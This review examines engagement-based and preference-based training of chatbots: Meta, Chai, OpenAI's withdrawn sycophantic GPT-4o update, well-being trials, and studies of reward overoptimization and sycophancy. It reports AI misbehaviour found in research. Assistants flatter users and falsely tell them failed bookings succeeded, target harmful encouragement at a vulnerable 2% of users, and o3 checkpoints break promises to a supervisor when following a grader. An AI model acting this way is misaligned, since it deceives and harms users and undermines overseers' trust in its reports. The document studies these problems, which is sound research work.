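Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. The researchers compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active between days 8 and 14. After controlling for the number of first-day prompts, the use of image generation and other factors, they found that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. A similar increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

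This comparison doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. Someone who arrives looking for a companion may both give hearts and return, whatever the chatbot's tone. The old chatbot also hadn't learned to solicit hearts from the people who gave them.

Even if the whole association were causal, it would imply almost no benefit from the training. The odds of retention are 1.08 times as high for each ten-percentage-point rise in the rate of hearts, and ten points is 100 times the usual rate. The most successful version raised the rate by only 0.028 points, which would multiply the odds by 1.08^0.0028, or about 1.0002. If 50% of new users normally stayed, then with that version 50.005% would.

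Han and colleagues could have checked this directly because they had randomly assigned users to versions, but they report only hearts from the live test, with no retention figures or satisfaction survey. Retention figures would not have settled the matter, since people can return to a chatbot out of habit or loneliness. The researchers later call hearts a "solid proxy" for true satisfaction, but their evidence better supports their earlier statement that they don't claim to optimise it.

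### Chai's engagement rewards

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging. The chatbot drafts four replies to each message, and a small reward model picks one. In the simplest version, it picks the reply that the user is most likely to answer.

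Hearts and conversation length reward opposite behaviour at the end of a chat, and neither reward depends on whether the chat should end. Meta's chatbot earned hearts by saying goodbye, while Chai's system would avoid saying goodbye because it gives the user a reason to stop.

Chai also tried predicting whether users would press a button to get a different reply. In a 30-day test, it randomly assigned new users to the original chatbot or to one of three versions with a reward model.

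| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies users regenerated | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one rewarded for continued conversation produced the longest chats but the smallest gain in retention. Rewarding replies that users didn't reject barely lengthened chats but produced twice that gain. The difference between the two gains is about twice their combined margin of error, so it is probably not due to chance.

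*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, found a similar conflict. The tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, while those who came most often had shorter sessions. This was only a correlation. People with long sessions may have been curious visitors who tried everything at once, and shorter chats might not have brought them back.

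Chai collected satisfaction ratings by asking users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars. Irvine and colleagues trained three more reward models on these ratings but report the results only as changes in conversation length. Using the model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and using the one for at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. The model for four stars had no clear effect. Avoiding bad replies therefore seems to have lengthened conversations more than seeking the best ones.

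The paper defines the share of high ratings as a way to evaluate chatbots, but gives no figures for how that share changed under any of the reward models. It therefore can't show whether users who talked longer, or came back more often, were more satisfied. The fall in regenerated replies may mean they were, but a user who has stopped caring about a conversation might also stop asking for better replies.

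### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it flattered them excessively. By 27 April, the company had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, and the process took about 24 hours.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In it, OpenAI promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. According to the longer account that OpenAI published on 2 May, the update added the reward based on thumbs ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main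 reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The thumbs data is therefore a likely cause but not a proven one. OpenAI writes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. To measure how much the thumbs contributed, the company would have had to train the same model with and without them, as Meta did with hearts. It has published no such comparison. (Controlled studies give better evidence of why people's preferences can reward sycophancy.)

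OpenAI's checks before the release gave conflicting results. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model based on the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

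It then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new models early.

### How much return visits counted

OpenAI doesn't specify in its accounts which user signals were positive. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said the released version, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

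The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to flatter users and prolong conversations. Employees set up a chat channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics. The Times gives no figures for the increase in return visits, so it isn't clear how much that increase influenced the decision, and OpenAI might have chosen HH based on users' preferences alone.

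Here the engagement measure and the users' stated preferences agreed, so a company that had ignored return visits and relied only on which replies people said they liked would have released the same model. The warning came from experts who judged the replies by a different standard.

It is less clear whether most users disliked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the complaints came from OpenAI's "most vocal" users, who may be more sensitive to flattery than others. The people in the A/B test may have enjoyed praise that would have annoyed them after a month, or many may never have grown annoyed, in which case the update gave them bad advice that they liked. A survey that followed ordinary users for several weeks could have shown which was true, but OpenAI withdrew the model after a few days.

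The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, also had problems. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the late March version partly because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

Training on users' preferences had begun well before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report on a method that employees called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. According to the Journal,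 some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

The method also increased use of ChatGPT. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) quotes a person who worked on the model describing the rise in daily users as "like a 'wow' bump". A side-by-side choice is closer to reported satisfaction than a heart is, because the service asks users to choose. But users may still pick the more flattering reply, and a model trained on millions of such choices may both please them and bring them back.

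### What OpenAI said it was optimising

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It added that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. On the same day, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

Whether people did what they came for is a better goal than how long they stayed, but it is harder to measure. A person can leave satisfied with a wrong answer about a lab result, and only a doctor might notice. OpenAI doesn't explain in the statement how it measures this kind of success. It does say that it tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which any company can read from its logs. OpenAI tracks this because it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

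Two months later, in October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees in a message that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman told employees in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

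That instruction does not necessarily mean repeating April's mistake. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing, and that it had changed its training to keep feedback from having too much influence. It has not published the weights it gives these signals, so outsiders can't check how much influence they now have.

### Heavy use and well-being

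In a four-week trial with 981 participants, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT were not doing particularly well, which suggests that frequent use is not a reliable sign of usefulness (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

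People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the study, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and reported more problematic use. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used it, so some people might have used it more because they were having a bad month.

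The engaging voice offers a better test because participants didn't choose it. It raised average use to 6.16 minutes a day, about 42% more than the 4.35 minutes for text. The neutral voice averaged 5.56 minutes. Among people with similar amounts of use, both voices were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, but this advantage shrank or disappeared with heavier use.

That comparison is hard to interpret because the voices changed how long people talked. Suppose a voice persuades contented people to chat for ten minutes, while only lonely people chat for that long by text. Comparing the ten-minute users would make the voice look beneficial even if it did nothing for anyone's loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to each version, without adjusting for time, would show the full effect of an engaging design.

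The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might explain both changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, which could have distorted the results if those who left had different experiences. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

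In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations on the live service for signs of emotional attachment, such as affectionate language. They also collected 4,076 survey responses. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed each sign rarely or never, but a small group showed some signs in more than half of their conversations.

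The survey found only small differences between heavy users and a random sample of voice users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, but most people in both groups did not see it as a friend. The survey may have missed some of the most attached users because it was optional and appeared only on the website, although the voice mode had first launched on phones.

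Neither study includes satisfaction with ChatGPT among its main outcomes. A lonely person might be very satisfied with a chatbot and also see less of their friends because of it. The studies are therefore evidence about whether heavy use is good for people, but not about whether engagement and reported satisfaction diverge.

Attachment is also difficult to detect in a product test because it is concentrated in a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's later estimate that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A test with 10,000 users would include about 15 of them. If an update lowered the satisfaction or well-being of those 15 people by one standard deviation (SD) and affected nobody else, the average would fall by 0.0015 SD, far too little to notice.

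Such harm could still be serious. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. We can't tell from these cases how often the chatbot caused the crisis, and OpenAI and others consider the chatbot's causal role unsettled.

### Company goals in 2026

The users most attached to GPT-4o often valued the qualities that worried OpenAI. The company replaced it with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored access after what the newsletter Platformer reported was the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. It later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose the model every day. Some of them objected that GPT-5.2, then the newest model, lacked GPT-4o's warmth, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to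 discourage the kind of relationships they had formed.

These people used the old model daily and said they preferred it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway, so it was not simply giving users whatever they would return to or say they liked. But the retirement probably reduced engagement only slightly, because so few people were still using the model. The 0.1% figure understates how many would have liked to keep it, since OpenAI had restored access only for paying subscribers.

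Evidence about other companies' training is thinner. The Nightly's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, describes how Elon Musk promoted a metric called "user active seconds" in meetings at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The metric is a simple measure of passive engagement, and promoting it contrasts with OpenAI's position that less time can be a sign of success. The report shows that Musk wanted employees to watch this metric, but not that xAI trained Grok to raise it.

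Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays the Journal's finding that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling with subscribers who cancelled. A target for weekly users is a business goal rather than a training reward, and a company can meet it through advertising, lower prices or a better product. But it also gives managers a reason to release whichever version brings more people back, and OpenAI's employees say that HH did so in its A/B test.

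## Controlled studies of assistants trained on ratings and preferences

Controlled studies can separate causes that overlapped in the GPT-4o update. Researchers can choose who gives the ratings, vary how strongly the training optimizes for them, and sometimes score the results against a standard not used in training.

### How preference training works

In the usual method, an assistant writes two replies to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. A reward model learns from many thousands of these choices to score replies. Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the assistant writes *n* drafts and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the assistant. In reinforcement learning, training alters the assistant so that it writes higher-scoring replies. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on people's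 choices.

When people choose between two replies, they are stating a preference. If assistants trained on these choices still go wrong, then replacing engagement with people's opinions is not enough to prevent it. However, the people choosing are often paid annotators, whose opinions may differ from users'.

### Pushing on a reward model

Asking people to judge every reply in a long training run would be far too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model's scores as the measure of the replies' true quality.

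They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of replies has moved from the original model's. If *d* is its square root, the gold score followed

best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back where it started at twice that distance. Best-of-*n* sampling has a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so if the gold score peaked at the best of 16 drafts, it would return to its starting value at about the best of 4,200.

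In the normal model described earlier, independent noise reduces the gain from selection but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues make the same point about their curves. Since the gold score fell, either the proxies' errors had an unusual distribution or another of the four proxy failures contributed.

Larger reward models did better, as did those trained on more comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped considerably, but training on the same ones four times did not. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

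The gold model's ratings are also more convenient to use than those of a crowd of people, because they are always consistent. The model was trained on human preferences, so the "true" reward in this experiment estimates what people would choose rather than what would be good for them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to stand in for true quality. Correcting for the length of replies did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, each round brings a smaller gain than the last. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)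 notes that Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. A company would need such a law to work out how many ratings to collect.

The rise and fall is not inevitable either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other patterns that theorists have derived, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. For example, a reward model that overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks the replies correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

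*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that got worse almost from the start of training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and only 4 right that the original had answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so a client who judged them by how lawyerly they sounded would have thought the model was improving.

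### Whether people reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are out of date, but researchers still cite the paper's explanation of the cause.

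"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined which features of a reply predict human preference. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the reply matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted which reply people had picked in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful replies also had an advantage.

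Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions, and asked crowdworkers to choose between a reply that explained the error and one that agreed with it convincingly. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to spot. For the hardest misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2 favoured the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The crowdworkers could not look anything up, but they also had no stake in the misconception. A user who already believed it would probably be harder to persuade with a correction.

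Optimising against Claude 2's preference model had mixed effects on how often replies repeated users' mistakes. Repetition fell when the researchers used the model to choose the best of up to 32 drafts, but rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Preference data that mildly favours agreement can therefore have different effects depending on how developers use it.

Researchers at Meta have since questioned whether the preference for agreement is a fault, since an assistant should agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore classified users' claims by validity before measuring how often people chose the more agreeable reply. Their automated grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test cases. They applied it to three datasets, with choices made by paid crowdworkers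 in HH-RLHF, visitors to a public website in Chatbot Arena, and annotators from five countries in Community Alignment.

| The preferred reply was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable than the other | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| "More" minus "less", valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
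| "More" minus "less", invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. The +23.4 for Chatbot Arena is alarming, since people there strongly favoured replies that endorsed mistaken views about morals or relationships. Annotators in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way, so the preference seems to depend on who is judging and how they understand their task.

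Optimisation can also amplify a weak preference. Suppose half of an assistant's drafts agree with the user, scores are normally distributed, and an agreeable draft outscores a disagreeable one 59% of the time. If the system keeps the highest-scoring of 64 drafts, it will choose an agreeable one more than two-thirds of the time, because a small difference in average score creates a larger imbalance among the highest scores.

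*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, were at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it. The models' developers had released a copy after each stage of training, and the study tested every copy for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing a user's opinions, and protecting a user's self-image. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A later stage had a larger effect in one case, when OLMo 3's rate of echoing opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during final training on tasks with checkable answers.

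This is good evidence against the idea that an honest model learns flattery from its raters, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. A model may first learn to imitate replies from other assistants that had already been through preference training, and could learn sycophancy from them. Sharma and colleagues had noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and argued that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have trained it out. In the open models, too, preference training never lowered a score by more than about six points. All three open models also learned from fixed, published datasets, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a company keeps retraining on its own users' reactions.

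### Flattering advice and the people who get it

Preference data shows which replies people choose but not how those replies affect them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When Reddit readers had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

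They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people chatted for eight turns about a real quarrel of their own with a model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. Participants in all three experiments answered on scales from 1 to 7. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues covered two of the three experiments.

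| Effect of the sycophantic replies, in points | Imagined quarrel, varying tone | Imagined quarrel, varying stated source | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

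When they wrote to the other person, half of the people who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Giving the reply a neutral, machine-like tone did not change these judgments, nor did telling people that an AI had written it. People who believed that the reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much.

Reported satisfaction and intended engagement rose together in these experiments, so a company that surveyed its users about the assistant after every conversation would have found nothing wrong. The researchers detected the harm only because they also asked participants about the quarrel.

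The lack of a neutral condition weakens the comparison. Cheng and colleagues left it out because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the alternative to flattery was disapproval. Some people may have disliked being criticised more than they liked being flattered, and a tactful reply that took both sides seriously might have been rated as highly as the sycophantic one. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the right, so some of the participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. After one session, the researchers recorded only whether participants intended to return, but the complaints about GPT-4o suggest that people can tire of flattery.

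### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant on feedback from simulated users, because it would be unethical to train one for weeks on real people's reactions to see whether it learns to harm them. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it to produce more of what users liked and less of what they didn't.

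Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a trip, but its booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and reacted badly when told about it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of travelling. In another setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage them because they gave good ratings to replies that did.

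The second setting would be unrealistic if every user rewarded encouragement, so the researchers had only a minority do so and the rest reward sound advice. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful advice almost only to them.

Invented ratings show why averages would hide this:

| Policy | Rating from 98% of users | Rating from 2% of users | Average |
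|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.790 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.116 |
| Encouragement for the 2% only | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

Targeting raises the average by just over 0.01, which a product team would hardly notice. Training can still find the improvement because it adjusts replies to each kind of user separately, and the gain is large for the 2%.

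Standard tests missed much of the problem. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the behaviour but improved the benchmark scores. The researchers also had another model veto harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the veto stopped the false confirmations but left the assistant steering people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

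Another language model played the users according to the researchers' instructions, so the experiment can show that training will lead an assistant to exploit a weakness if users have it, but not how many real people do. Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. In that setting, users who took harmful advice then had a good experience and rated the assistant more highly. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two, although theory suggests that longer horizons should make manipulation worse. However, the same behaviour appeared in a different family of models, including one more than three times as large. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct.

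### Tracking the grader

An assistant can earn high ratings because it does what users want, or because it has learned to predict whatever the grader rewards. The two can't be told apart as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. OpenAI summarised the work in July 2026 as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

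The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks, while users prefer single ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both styles work equally well, so if each copy uses the style it learned the grader rewards, the model is following the grader over the user.

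They applied the test to four copies saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the late copies tended to follow the grader more than the early ones did, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents put two of the other authorities in conflict with each other, the results changed comparatively little.

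Another test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then giving it a task it could finish only by breaking the promise. The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time after reading in documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It did so 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For the early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

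These copies all came from one training run and are not the o3 that the public used. The tasks were mostly short programming problems, and a program graded the code instead of a user, so the experiment bears on user ratings only indirectly. Højmark and colleagues argue that learning what graders reward is useful across many tasks, which would make it a likely result of any long training against a score. If they are right, better user ratings would not by themselves show that an assistant had learned to serve its users.

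### Where feedback has helped

These results do not show that human feedback makes assistants worse overall. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score rose before it fell, so a developer who stops near the peak keeps most of the benefit. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that preference training raises human evaluators' ratings of replies, and found that the preference data rewards truthfulness as well as agreement.

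*Reward-Driven Interaction* (2025) reports a live test in a voice assistant that handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. Half the users got an assistant that relied on one model of user satisfaction, and half got an alternative. The paper's new method did better after speech-recognition errors and on less common subjects. Expert annotators judged whether users were satisfied, so the test doesn't show that users noticed an improvement. Users also correct a voice assistant at once when it plays the wrong song, which makes its mistakes far easier to learn from than bad advice about a marriage.

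Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before their preference model scored it. This consistently made the model's choices less sycophantic, but left plenty of room for improvement. When selecting the best of 4,096 drafts from a model instructed to flatter, the ordinary preference model chose a sycophantic reply for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

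*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to preference data and proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with the user inappropriately. The method needs a detector that can tell when agreement is inappropriate, because a crude one would penalize an assistant even for confirming that Paris is the capital of France.

Richer feedback may also help. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a way to train models on users' next messages, such as a complaint that the code still crashes. When the next message was unrelated to the reply, the method produced almost no training signal, so a change of subject did not count for or against the reply. This is an advantage over rewarding conversation length, which treats every message as a success. However, a follow-up message can reveal only the mistakes that the user has noticed.

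Another option is to change who gives the feedback. The small gaps in Community Alignment suggest that this could matter as much as any change to the algorithm.

### Choosing content and writing it

Reinforcement learning changes what an assistant writes, whereas best-of-*n* sampling only ranks replies it has already written, much as a feed ranks existing videos. A feed can do no worse than show the worst videos in its pool. Creators adapt to what the feed rewards, but this takes time, and other viewers, journalists and moderators can see the result. An assistant trained with reinforcement learning can write a misleading reply to suit one person's wishes, and usually nobody else will read it.

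The assistant may also control the evidence that users rely on when they rate it. A viewer who has watched a video knows whether it was funny, even if its title was misleading. The users in the booking experiment gave good ratings because the assistant had told them that they had a ticket, and they would have learned otherwise only at the airport, long after giving the rating. Cheng and colleagues' participants might never have learned the truth, since the advice that they rated highly had also made them surer that they were right.

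A feed uses information about a person to choose a subject or a point of view, and an assistant can use it to change its answer to the same question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a description of the user placed just before the question, and the description raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Using paid annotators offers some protection because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Training on users' own ratings removes that protection.

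Feeds can change people's tastes over months, but an assistant can influence a person within the conversation they are about to rate, using arguments written for that purpose. Developers therefore need some evidence that the assistant did not write, such as an airline's record of a booking, a doctor's opinion of the medical advice, or the other person's account of a quarrel.
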